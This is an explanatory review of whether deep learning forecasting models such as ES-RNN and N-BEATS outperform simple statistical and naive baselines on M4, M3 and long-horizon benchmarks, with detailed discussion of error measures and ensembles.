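# Whether deep learning forecasters beat simple baselines on M4 and similar benchmarks

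## The forecasting tasks, the simple baselines and the error measures

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity use, from its past values. Statisticians have had workable methods for this since the 1950s, most of them short formulas with a few parameters. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, came to the field late. Since 2018, researchers have published many networks that they report are more accurate than simpler methods. Other researchers have re-run the comparisons and often found that the advantage was smaller than reported or disappeared.

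Whether the networks beat simple baselines depends on the task and the baseline. Researchers have tested the networks on two quite different tasks, and they have used "simple baseline" to mean at least three things: a rule that repeats an old value, a classical statistical method, and a linear regression. The error measures also differ.

### Many short series, or a few long recordings

The older of the two tasks comes from M4, the fourth in a series of forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and used 100,000 real-life series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that the organisers drew these series at random from a database of 900,000. Most come from business, finance, economics and demography. Entrants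 received the history of each series and forecast a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon. The organisers held back the true values and scored the forecasts against them.

| Frequency | Series | Shortest history | Mean history | Horizon | Season length used in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 92 | 8 | 4 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 216 | 18 | 12 |
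| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 1,022 | 13 | 1 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 2,357 | 14 | 1 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 854 | 48 | 24 |

The mean histories in the table are the mean series lengths given in *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) minus the horizon, because those lengths include the test values. The other columns follow *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019). Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the collection and dominate any overall score, so M4 mostly tests forecasts of short series.

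The series are also unrelated for practical purposes. The organisers removed the names and dates, and the sample periods differ, so one series may end years after another. Castle and colleagues point out that this rules out forecasting one variable from another.

Each M4 series has only one test period. Castle and colleagues moved the starting point of one-step forecasts back through the yearly data and found that the ranking of simple methods could change from one period to the next. The scores varied about as much across M4's 23,000 yearly series as across the 645 in its predecessor, M3. M4's 100,000 series therefore give less protection than one might expect against a test period that happens to favor one method.

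The long-horizon benchmark has a few long recordings, each with several channels measured in parallel. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, describe the nine datasets in common use:

| Dataset | Content | Channels | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil and load readings from electricity transformers (the electrical device) | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour |
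| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same kind of readings | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 clients | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | Air temperature, humidity and other indicators, Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness, United States | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

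Researchers cut each recording into sliding windows, each starting one step after the last. A window holds *L* past values, called the look-back window, followed by the *H* values to forecast. With *L* = 96 and *H* = 720, ETTh1 yields 17,420 − 96 − 720 + 1 = 16,605 windows if one ignores the split into training, validation and test periods. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, so they amount to far fewer than 16,605 independent trials.

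The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, except on the short ILI dataset, where they are 24, 36, 48 and 60. The length of a step depends on the dataset, so 720 steps cover thirty days of Traffic but only five days of Weather. Experimenters choose the length of the look-back window, and it varies between papers.

Papers on newer networks often report both tasks. *Time-VLM* (2025) and *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), for instance, use M4 as their "short-term" test alongside the long-horizon datasets.

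### Three things called a simple baseline

The simplest baselines are the naive rules. With *T* observations in the history, the plain version repeats the last one at every future step *h*:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T$$

The seasonal version repeats the last value from the same season, so that next March's forecast is last March's figure. For a season of *m* steps,

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m(k+1)}, \qquad k = \lfloor (h-1)/m \rfloor .$$

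M4's reference method, Naive2, is a third variant. It first tests whether the series is seasonal. With *r<sub>j</sub>* for the correlation between the series and itself *j* steps earlier, and *S* for the length of the season, the test statistic is

$$R = \frac{T\, r_S^2}{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{S-1} r_j^2},$$

and Naive2 treats the series as seasonal if *R* is significant at the 10% level. It then divides each value by a seasonal factor (how far that month or quarter typically lies above or below a moving average), repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies the seasonal factors back in. On yearly data this reduces to the plain rule. Castle and colleagues criticise the test because it presupposes little correlation between neighbouring values, whereas M4 series are highly persistent. As a result it finds seasonality too often.

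A statistical baseline has parameters that the forecaster estimates from the history of the one series at hand. Simple exponential smoothing is the basic case. Its forecast is a weighted average of all past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor going back in time:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \alpha y_T + \alpha(1-\alpha)\, y_{T-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2 y_{T-2} + \dots$$

The forecast is the same for every *h*. At α = 1 the formula becomes the naive rule, and as α approaches 0 the weights even out towards a plain average. Holt's method adds a slope. It keeps a running estimate of the level, ℓ, and of the growth per step, *b*, and forecasts along a straight line:

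$$\hat y_{T+h} = \ell_T + h\, b_T$$

Straight lines tend to overshoot at longer horizons, as Agathangelou and colleagues note, and damped smoothing corrects for this by replacing *h* with φ + φ² + … + φ<sup>*h*</sup>, where φ is below 1, so that the line bends towards flat. Comb, the benchmark that M4's organisers set for all entries, is the plain average of the three:

$$\hat y^{\,\text{Comb}} = \tfrac13\left(\hat y^{\,\text{simple}} + \hat y^{\,\text{Holt}} + \hat y^{\,\text{damped}}\right)$$

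Theta, the method with the lowest percentage error in M3, comes close to being a member of the same family. It fits a straight line with slope τ through the whole history, subtracts half of that trend, smooths what is left, and adds the half-trend back:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \text{SES}\!\left[\,y_t - \tfrac12\tau(t-1)\right] + \tfrac12\tau\,(T+h-1)$$

Here SES is the simple exponential smoothing forecast of the series in brackets. To understand why Theta does well, Castle and colleagues built a reduced version that keeps the halved trend and one estimated correction to the last value. They list damping trends first among their principles for economic forecasting. ARIMA, the other classical method that recurs in these comparisons, models the differences between successive values as a weighted sum of recent differences and recent forecast errors. Simple exponential smoothing is a special case of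 ARIMA.

The third kind of baseline is a linear map from the look-back window to the horizon. Write **x** for the *L* values in the window and **ŷ** for the *H* forecasts. Then

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = W\mathbf x,$$

where *W* is a table of *H* × *L* weights. Each future step has its own row, and so its own weighted sum of the past.

The linear baseline and exponential smoothing both forecast with a weighted sum of past values, but the linear baseline has far more free weights. In simple exponential smoothing, one number, α, determines all the weights, and a dozen observations are enough to estimate it. With a look-back window of 336 and a horizon of 720, *W* has 241,920 weights, and estimating them takes thousands of example windows. The linear baseline is simple in structure, but it is a machine learning model, and a single yearly M4 series of 13 values is too short to fit one.

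The dispute over M4 was about statistical baselines. Agathangelou and colleagues summarise the organisers' conclusion that pure machine learning entries failed to outperform the benchmark, and Oreshkin and colleagues designed N-BEATS, a network without any statistical component, to refute it. The dispute over the long-horizon benchmark began when Zeng and colleagues compared five Transformers with one-layer linear baselines. Results from one dispute are weak evidence in the other, because a network that beats Comb on yearly sales figures may still lose to a linear map on hourly electricity data.

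### One model for all series, and all steps at once

Both neural networks and simple baselines can be global or local. A global method trains a single model on many series, while a local method builds a separate model for each series, as standard statistical methods do. Smyl (2020), who won M4, describes global training, or cross-learning, as a requirement for machine learning to succeed at forecasting.

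N-BEATS uses global training on M4. Each training step picks 1,024 series of one frequency at random, chooses a point near the end of each history, and adjusts the shared weights to predict the values after that point from the values before it. When the network forecasts a series, its only input is that series' past. Global training therefore shares patterns across series without using one series' values to forecast another, so it works on M4 even though the series can't be aligned in time. Smyl's entry combined separate smoothing parameters for each series with a network shared among them.

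The linear baseline is also global, since Zeng and colleagues use the same *W* for every channel of a dataset. It does not use one channel's values to forecast another. When a network beats exponential smoothing, part of the gain may come from pooling the data, and a much simpler global model might achieve the same. Comparing the network with a linear baseline that has shared weights helps check this.

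The other choice is how to forecast more than one step. An iterated forecaster predicts one step, appends the prediction to the history as if it were an observed value, and repeats. A direct forecaster has a separate output for each of the *H* steps and produces them all at once.

Suppose each value's distance from a series' average is 0.95 times the previous distance, plus noise, and a forecaster estimates the factor as 0.90. If the series is now 100 units above its average, the forecaster predicts that it will be 90 units above at the next step, when the correct forecast is 95. Applying the estimated factor 24 times gives a forecast of 0.90<sup>24</sup> × 100, or about 8, when the correct forecast is 0.95<sup>24</sup> × 100, or about 29. The error has grown from 5 to 21. A direct forecaster estimates the 24-step factor directly from the data, so it does not compound the one-step error.

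Iterated forecasts vary less from sample to sample than direct ones, and Zeng and colleagues recommend them for short horizons when an accurate one-step model is available. They also noticed that every non-Transformer baseline in the earlier Transformer papers used iterated forecasts, while newer Transformers forecast directly. They hypothesized that much of the reported improvement came from this difference.

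### Transformers and patches

A Transformer is a neural network built around attention, an operation that mixes pieces of the input according to how they relate to each other. The pieces are tokens, which in language models are words or parts of words. For each token *i*, attention computes a weighted average over all tokens *j*:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

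Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is a vector computed from token *j*, and the weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* depend on how well tokens *i* and *j* match. These attention weights change with every input, whereas the linear baseline's weights *W* are fixed after training. In principle, a Transformer can therefore treat a holiday week differently from an ordinary one, but this flexibility also gives it more ways to fit noise.

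Attention by itself does not use the order of its inputs, so the designer has to add information about position to each token. Critics have emphasized this limitation because order carries most of the information in forecasting. Many Transformers, unlike the basic linear baseline, also receive covariates, which are extra inputs such as the hour of the day or the day of the week.

Early forecasting Transformers such as Informer treated each time step as a token. A single reading of electricity load has little meaning on its own, and the number of token pairs grows with the square of the window length. Patching addresses both problems by cutting the series into short segments and using each segment as one token.

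TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is a current example. It is a pretrained forecasting model, trained once on a large collection of series and then applied to new ones without further training. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that it uses patches of 32 points and accepts up to 15,360 points. With one token per patch, the longest input is 480 tokens, so full attention along time involves at most about 230,000 pairs, compared with 236 million if each point were a token. TimesFM-3 also forecasts directly, producing the whole horizon in one pass.

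### What the error measures reward

M4 has two basic measures, both of which average over the *H* forecast steps. The first, sMAPE, is a percentage error:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\left(|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|\right)/2}$$

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) measures error relative to the size of the values, so a miss of 10 on a series near 100 counts as much as a miss of 1,000 on a series near 10,000. Because the forecast also appears in the denominator, a forecast that is too low gets a larger error than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%. Adding a constant to a series also changes its score, as Castle and colleagues note. The same absolute errors give a lower percentage on a series that lies further above zero.

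MASE divides the average absolute error by *Q*, the average absolute error that a seasonal naive rule made within the history. With *e<sub>h</sub>* for the forecast error at step *h*,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\left(|e_1| + \dots + |e_H|\right)/H}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1| + \dots + |y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average absolute error by how much the series usually moves, so the unit and level of the series don't affect it. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) showed that MASE still works on ordinary series where other measures become infinite or undefined.

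A method can have a MASE above 1 without forecasting worse than the naive rule. For yearly data, MASE divides the average error over six steps by the naive rule's one-step error, and errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. On a pure random walk, where each change is independent of the last, no method can beat the naive rule on average, yet the naive rule itself scores about 1.8.

Published formulas for MASE differ in the denominator. Agathangelou, Castle and Ebrahim and colleagues give the version above, which takes the denominator from the history alone. The denominator printed by Oreshkin and colleagues extends into the test period, and the one in *Time-VLM* uses only the test period, which leaves five differences to average for a yearly series. Scores computed with different denominators are not comparable, though the code behind a paper may well compute something other than its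 printed formula.

M4's ranking used OWA, the average of the two measures after dividing each by the score of Naive2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac12\left[\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right]$$

Naive2 has an OWA of 1 by definition. *Neural forecasting at scale* (2021) explains that an OWA of 0.90 means a forecast is on average 10% better than Naive2 on both measures, though a gain of 5% on one and 15% on the other would give the same OWA.

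The division takes place after summing over all series, as the formula in *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) shows, so hard series weigh more. Suppose a method halves Naive2's error on an easy series, from 4 to 2, and matches it on a hard one, at 40. The ratio of the sums is 42/44, or 0.95, whereas the average of the two ratios would be 0.75.

Error levels also differ widely between frequencies. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reproduces competition figures in which Naive2 has an sMAPE of 16.3 on yearly series and 3.0 on daily ones. A 10% improvement on a typical yearly series therefore counts more than five times as much as a 10% improvement on a typical daily one in the sMAPE half of the score.

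How hard Comb is to beat also depends on the frequency of the series. Its OWA is 0.867 on yearly series, 0.920 on monthly and 0.978 on daily, where it hardly improves on repeating the last value. On hourly series its OWA is 1.556, much worse than Naive2, so "the M4 benchmark" is easy to beat on hourly data.

On the long-horizon benchmark the main measure is the mean squared error. For *C* channels,

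$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{HC}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(x_{c,h}-\hat x_{c,h}\right)^2,$$

averaged over all test windows. Squaring makes an error of 2 count four times as much as an error of 1, so MSE rewards the avoidance of large misses. The best forecast under MSE is the mean of the possible outcomes, while under absolute error, as in MASE, it is their median. When the future is very uncertain, a smooth curve through the middle scores well on MSE even if the real series never looks like that.

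Researchers first standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training period. A constant forecast at the training mean then has an MSE of roughly 1, provided that the test period resembles the training period. Zeng and colleagues report that repeating the last value over 96 steps gives an MSE of 1.588 on Electricity, worse than that constant forecast, because a reading taken at night is a poor forecast for noon. On Exchange, the same method gives 0.081, level with the best linear model in their comparison.

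MSE has no reference point like the Naive2 score of 1, so a reader cannot tell from an MSE of 0.3 alone whether a forecaster is useful. On Exchange, repeating the last value beat every Transformer in the standard results tables, but the tables did not show this until Zeng and colleagues added a row for that baseline.

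## The M4 competition of 2018 and the neural network N-BEATS

M4 entrants could not see the outcomes, so the competition was a stricter test than most later comparisons, in which researchers could download the true values before designing their models.

*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' report, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. All six pure machine learning entries were less accurate than Comb, and only one was more accurate than Naive2. The winner, surprisingly, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, with an sMAPE close to 10% lower than Comb's.

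| Method | What it is | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN (1st) | Exponential smoothing per series plus a shared network | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA (2nd) | Average of mostly statistical forecasts with learned weights | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| ProLogistica Soft (3rd) | Weighted average of statistical forecasts | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri (8th) | Theta on transformed data | 11.986 | 0.861 |
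| Theta | Statistical baseline | 12.309 | 0.897 |
| Comb | Average of three smoothing methods | 12.555 | 0.898 |
| Best pure machine learning entry (23rd) | Machine learning without a statistical method | 12.894 | 0.915 |
| Naive2 | Naive baseline | 13.564 | 1.000 |

The baseline scores are reproducible. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), a paper on an open-source forecasting library, reports that a re-run of Theta came close to the published scores at every frequency.

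The runner-up, FFORMA, contains no deep network. It takes a weighted average of forecasts from seven statistical methods and one machine learning method. It uses machine learning mainly to set the weights, which gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) compute from measured features of each series.

A much simpler combination also did well. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, by Petropoulos and Svetunkov, describes the sixth-placed entry, which took the median of forecasts from exponential smoothing, a variant called complex exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a version of Theta. According to figures from Agathangelou and colleagues, its sMAPE was 5.3% lower than Comb's, compared with 6.6% lower for FFORMA and 9.4% lower for the winner. The median of four standard methods therefore achieved more than half of the winner's improvement over Comb.

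A single statistical method could improve considerably on the Comb benchmark. Castle and colleagues explain that Legaki and Koutsouri applied Theta after a Box-Cox transformation, which can leave the values as they are, take their logarithms or do something in between. Their entry's OWA was 4% below that of plain Theta. Comb is a fair reference point, but the best statistical methods in 2018 were noticeably more accurate.

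The ranking of the top two methods also depends on which series are scored. Over all 48,000 monthly series, the winner had an OWA of 0.836 and the runner-up 0.858. On the monthly M4 series that Ebrahim and colleagues scored in 2026, the runner-up did better, with 0.831 against the winner's 0.848. Both beat every pretrained forecasting model in that test.

### How ES-RNN combines smoothing with a network

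Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, built the winning entry, ES-RNN, which he describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020). ES-RNN first represents each series by a level and a set of seasonal factors. A network shared among the series then forecasts how each one will move away from its level.

The smoothing part uses two updating formulas. For a series with *K* observations per season cycle (12 for monthly data), the level ℓ and the seasonal factors *s* follow

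$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+K} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t .$$

These are the formulas of Holt-Winters smoothing, the seasonal extension of Holt's method, with the linear trend removed. Each series has its own α, β and initial seasonal factors, so a monthly series has 14 parameters of its own.

ES-RNN then puts all series on a common scale. It takes a window of recent values, divides each value by the latest level in the window and by its seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. The results lie near 0 whether the series is measured in cars or billions of dollars. The network also receives a code for the series' category, such as finance or demography.

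The network is recurrent: it moves along the series one window at a time and carries a memory from each position to the next. Its units are LSTMs (long short-term memory cells), a standard design for keeping information over many steps. Smyl's version is also "dilated", meaning that some layers take their memory from several steps back, for instance twelve months, instead of from the step before. At each position the network puts out a number *g<sub>h</sub>* for every step of the horizon. ES-RNN then reverses the scaling:

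$$\hat y_{T+h} = e^{g_h}\;\ell_T\; s_{T+h}$$

Suppose the latest level is 200 and the seasonal factor for next January is 1.1. If the network outputs 0, the forecast is 220, the same as seasonal smoothing without a trend would give. If it outputs 0.02, the forecast is about 224. The smoothing formulas supply the starting level and the seasonal shape, and the network supplies the trend, which can curve, unlike Holt's straight line.

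Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, adjusts ES-RNN's shared weights and the parameters of each series together, in small steps that reduce the forecast error. A conventional pipeline removes seasonality before training the network, so errors in the seasonal adjustment stay in the data. In ES-RNN, training also changes the seasonal adjustment when that improves the forecasts.

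Smyl submitted forecasts averaged over many models. He trained the system six to nine times from different random starting points and averaged the forecasts from the last few passes through the data in each run. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly series, he also trained several models side by side and assigned each series to the models that had forecast its history best.

### Why the winner's margin is not a result for networks alone

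ES-RNN differs from Comb in having a neural network, training across series, smoothing parameters fitted jointly with the forecasts, and an ensemble (a set of models whose forecasts are combined). Smyl's article gives no M4 score for the network without the smoothing formulas, so how much each of these contributed to the 9.4% is unknown.

Smyl's earlier experiments suggest that the exponential smoothing in ES-RNN mattered. The pure neural networks he had built for M3 beat the classical statistical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones, from which he had first removed seasonality with a separate procedure. His own extensions of Holt and Holt-Winters smoothing were more accurate than his networks in every category of M3. He developed ES-RNN while trying to bring the ideas in those smoothing models into a network.

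How the two parts were combined mattered a lot. Smyl added a penalty to the training objective to keep the level smooth. With a smooth level, the network mainly fit the trend rather than spurious seasonal patterns. He considers it conceivable that the entry would not have won without this penalty.

He also tuned the method to the competition by concentrating on yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which determine the overall score. He reports that the accuracy on daily and weekly series was poor. He later brought those forecasts up to the level of the best benchmarks by giving the smoothing parameters a learning rate three times as large.

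The M4 organisers argued that hybrids and combinations were the way forward. ES-RNN is good evidence that a hybrid can work. However, the poor results of six pure machine-learning entries are only weak evidence that other approaches cannot, and these results do not show that a network needs exponential smoothing.

### How much the six machine learning entries could show

According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), only eight of the 49 competitors used machine learning, and two of those eight combined it with statistical methods. The six entries that used only machine learning came 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th among 60 methods. Six entries are a small sample of what machine learning can do, and their ranks reflect who entered as much as the methods they used.

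The organisers later conceded much of this. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) report that several commentators on M4 had complained that forecasting studies did not fully exploit recent advances in deep learning. One of these commentators, Michael Brundage, praised the competition in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019) but pointed to differences between it and the problems practitioners face. Makridakis and colleagues answer that no mature software for deep forecasting was publicly available at the time. They add that no M4 participant used a deep learning forecasting model, which made it impossible to assess such models. This slightly overstates the case, since ES-RNN contains a network of several layers, but it is true of the pure entries.

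The best of the six was also closer to the benchmark than its rank suggests. Its OWA of 0.915 is 2% worse than Comb's. On yearly series it scored 0.859, slightly better than Comb's 0.867. Its deficit came from the monthly series, where it scored 0.941 against 0.920. So the objection to the general claim holds, because M4 showed that these six entries were poor but left open how a better network would perform, and N-BEATS provided one a year later.

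### N-BEATS: blocks that subtract what they explain

Oreshkin and colleagues built N-BEATS without any statistical component. It consists of blocks of ordinary fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It uses no recurrence or attention.

Each block receives a window of past values, between two and seven times as long as the horizon. Four layers turn the window into two short lists of coefficients. The block uses one list to produce a forecast of the next *H* values and the other to produce a "backcast", an approximation of the window it has just received. It then subtracts the backcast from its input and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts:

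$$\mathbf x_{\ell+1} = \mathbf x_\ell - \hat{\mathbf x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{\mathbf y} = \sum_\ell \hat{\mathbf y}_\ell$$

Here **x**<sub>ℓ</sub> is the input of block ℓ, and **x̂**<sub>ℓ</sub> and **ŷ**<sub>ℓ</sub> are its backcast and forecast.

For example, a network might receive the window 10, 14, 12, 16 and forecast the next two values. The first block could backcast the straight line 11, 12, 13, 14 and extend it to forecast 15, 16. Subtracting this backcast from the window leaves −1, 2, −1, 2. The second block backcasts this alternation exactly, leaving only zeros for a third block, and forecasts −1, 2. The two forecasts sum to 14, 18, which continues both the trend and the alternation.

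The generic version of N-BEATS has 30 blocks, each with five layers including its output layer. Training determines what shapes the blocks can produce, and there is no reason for them to correspond to a trend or a season. The interpretable version restricts the shapes so that a user can see the trend and the seasonal part separately. Its first three blocks can produce only slowly changing curves (polynomials of low degree), and the next three can produce only repeating waves (sums of sines and cosines).

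The OWA scores on M4 by frequency are as follows, with the overall sMAPE in the last column:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily, hourly | All | sMAPE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pure machine learning entry | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.991 | 0.915 | 12.894 |
| ES-RNN | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 | 11.374 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 | 11.168 |
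| N-BEATS, interpretable | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.798 | 11.174 |
| N-BEATS, both together | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 | 11.135 |

The best N-BEATS score is 3% better than the winner's in OWA and 2% better in sMAPE. It is 11% better than Comb's, but only between 5% and 6% better than that of the third-placed entry, a weighted average of statistical forecasts. Many later deep learning papers report a considerably worse M4 score for N-BEATS than this.

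The lead of N-BEATS over ES-RNN varies across types of series. Oreshkin and colleagues divided M4 into 31 groups by frequency and subject. The two models clearly differed in about 18 of these groups, and N-BEATS had a statistically significant advantage in most of them. On monthly microeconomic series, however, its sMAPE was 0.34 points higher than ES-RNN's, about ten times the standard error of the difference. That group has 10,975 series, more than a tenth of M4.

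There is some disagreement over whether N-BEATS is a pure neural network. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, call it a hybrid because it combines a network with the traditional decomposition into trend and seasonality. That description fits the interpretable version, but the generic version has no such component and is just as accurate, so the decomposition cannot explain N-BEATS's advantage.

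By 2022, Cawood and van Zyl had also combined ES-RNN's forecasts with those of four statistical methods. FFORMA's learned weighting worked best on average, and they report hybrid results competitive with those of N-BEATS, a pure neural network.

N-BEATS was designed after the M4 organisers had released the test values, an advantage no entrant had. Its designers followed proper procedure by choosing their settings on the last part of each series' history rather than on the test period. But they also knew what had won, and they published design comparisons on the test data. Results on other collections make it less likely that they fitted the design to M4. The same architecture had an sMAPE of 12.37 on M3, compared with 13.01 for Theta, and it also beat the best published results on a collection of tourism series.

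### What the design and the ensemble contribute

Oreshkin and colleagues removed connections from the generic network to see which ones mattered, using 18 models for each variant. The complete network had an OWA of 0.803. When they removed the subtraction and gave every block the original window, the OWA rose to 0.822, almost exactly ES-RNN's score. Removing both the subtraction and the summing of forecasts left a plain network of the same depth, which scored 1.030, worse than Naive2.

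In this last result, a very deep network with modern training, an ensemble of 18 models and access to all 100,000 series still lost to a naive rule. This bears on the objection about weak entries, because the 2018 entries could have ranked low without being carelessly built. A network needed a particular arrangement of layers to do well on M4.

Increasing the generic network's depth from one block to thirty reduced its sMAPE on the validation data by only 2%, from 11.154 to 10.937.

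The published scores come from large ensembles. Each version of N-BEATS consists of 180 separately trained networks, and its forecast is the median of their forecasts. Each network minimises one of three error measures and receives one of six window lengths. Each of the 18 combinations has ten networks, which start from different random weights.

Most of the 180 models add little accuracy. Using only 18 raises the generic version's OWA from 0.797 to 0.803, making it 0.8% worse (Oreshkin and colleagues put the loss at less than 0.5%). An ensemble of 18 would still have beaten ES-RNN. A single network might not have, since Makridakis and colleagues describe the individual networks in N-BEATS as relatively inaccurate. Oreshkin and colleagues also found that ensembling prevented overfitting far better than the usual techniques, which improved the individual networks but made the ensemble worse.

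Ensembling is not in itself an unfair advantage, because all the top M4 entries used it and Comb also combines three methods. But it does increase computing time. Training one network for all of M4 took between 30 minutes and two hours on a graphics processor, so training 180 networks takes between 90 and 360 hours.

### The re-test on M3

Makridakis and colleagues later tested four deep learning models on all 3,003 series of M3, using GluonTS, Amazon's library for deep forecasting, which had not existed when they organised M4. Two of the models were DeepAR, a recurrent network trained across series, and a plain feed-forward network with up to three hidden layers. The others were a Transformer and WaveNet, which was designed to generate audio and applies filters that reach progressively further into the past.

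They tuned each model's settings on the last part of the history and then trained 50 copies from different random starts. Each model's forecast was the median of its 50 copies, and the deep ensemble's forecast was the median of all 200. Their main statistical baseline was a two-model ensemble, the median of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts. ETS picks a suitable form of exponential smoothing for each series. They also added a linear regression with weights shared across series.

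The table gives the sMAPE by number of steps ahead. The horizon is six steps for yearly series and eight for quarterly series, so the figures for steps 13 to 18 come from monthly series alone.

| Method | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–12 | Steps 13–18 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 13.55 | 15.58 | 19.58 | 15.46 |
| Comb | 12.02 | 13.15 | 17.22 | 13.51 |
| Theta | 11.49 | 12.92 | 16.67 | 13.05 |
| ARIMA and ETS, median | 11.43 | 12.75 | 16.80 | 13.04 |
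| Shared linear regression | 14.36 | 17.40 | 22.03 | 16.99 |
| DeepAR | 11.11 | 12.77 | 15.99 | 12.71 |
| Feed-forward | 11.95 | 12.98 | 16.82 | 13.37 |
| Transformer | 11.75 | 13.32 | 17.05 | 13.42 |
| WaveNet | 13.28 | 13.14 | 16.41 | 13.96 |
| All four deep models, median | 10.95 | 12.03 | 15.36 | 12.27 |

Only one of the four deep models, DeepAR, beat Theta overall, even with 50 copies of each model. The combination of all four did better than anything else in the table, with an sMAPE 5.9% below that of the statistical ensemble. Its sMAPE of 12.27 was also close to the 12.37 of N-BEATS, a quite different set of networks.

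Since the deep ensemble draws on four kinds of model and the statistical one on only two, Makridakis and colleagues also tested the deep models in pairs. Every pair beat the statistical ensemble, by 0.4% to 6.1%. They then repeated the main comparison over two successive test periods, and the deep ensemble was 6.7% better on average. The additional period matters because rankings can change between periods.

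The deep ensemble's advantage would have been smaller against a stronger statistical baseline. Two individual statistical methods from other studies do better on M3 than the pair of ARIMA and ETS. An optimised version of Theta has an sMAPE of 12.90, and a method that combines smoothing, Theta and reduced seasonal factors has 12.71. Against the latter, the ensemble's advantage falls from 5.9% to 3.5%. The four-method median that Petropoulos and Svetunkov entered in M4 would be the natural comparison for an ensemble of four networks. Makridakis and colleagues cite its good result there, but their own baseline uses only two methods.

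The shared linear regression tests another possible explanation, that the networks gain simply from training on many series at once. It beat both ARIMA and ETS on yearly series but did worse than Naive2 overall, mainly because of its large errors on quarterly and monthly data. Pooling the data is therefore not enough to explain the deep ensemble's result. However, the regression was a weak representative of linear models. It was trained to predict one step and applied repeatedly to forecast the rest, with a look-back window no longer than the horizon. The linear baselines on the long-horizon benchmark forecast all steps directly and usually receive much longer windows.

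### Short horizons, long horizons and computing time

The deep ensemble's advantage over the statistical ensemble grows with the horizon. Both have an sMAPE of 8.35 one step ahead, but the deep ensemble is 10.3% better at step 18. Makridakis and colleagues also examined the 1,045 longest monthly series separately. On these, the deep ensemble is 8.1% worse at the first step, becomes more accurate than the statistical ensemble at the fourth and is 8.4% better at the eighteenth. Its average advantage on these series is 5.1% in sMAPE but only 2.3% in MASE.

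Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the training objective was responsible. ARIMA and ETS minimise the error one step ahead, whereas the deep models minimise it over the whole horizon. To test this, they fitted Holt's method to the 1,045 series twice, first minimising the error one step ahead and then the average error over 18 steps. The first version was better at short horizons and the second at long ones. Some of the networks' advantage at long horizons may therefore come from their training objective, which a statistical method can also use.

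The two ensembles differ much more in computing time than in accuracy. For the 1,045 monthly series, the statistical ensemble took 78 minutes and the deep ensemble 20,680 minutes, or more than 14 days. These figures exclude the search for good settings, which took another 7,289 hours for the four deep models. About 75 networks would have given nearly the same accuracy as 200 in roughly a third of the computing time, and parallel processors would shorten the wait. Even so, a company that forecasts thousands of products every week might reasonably prefer the statistical ensemble.

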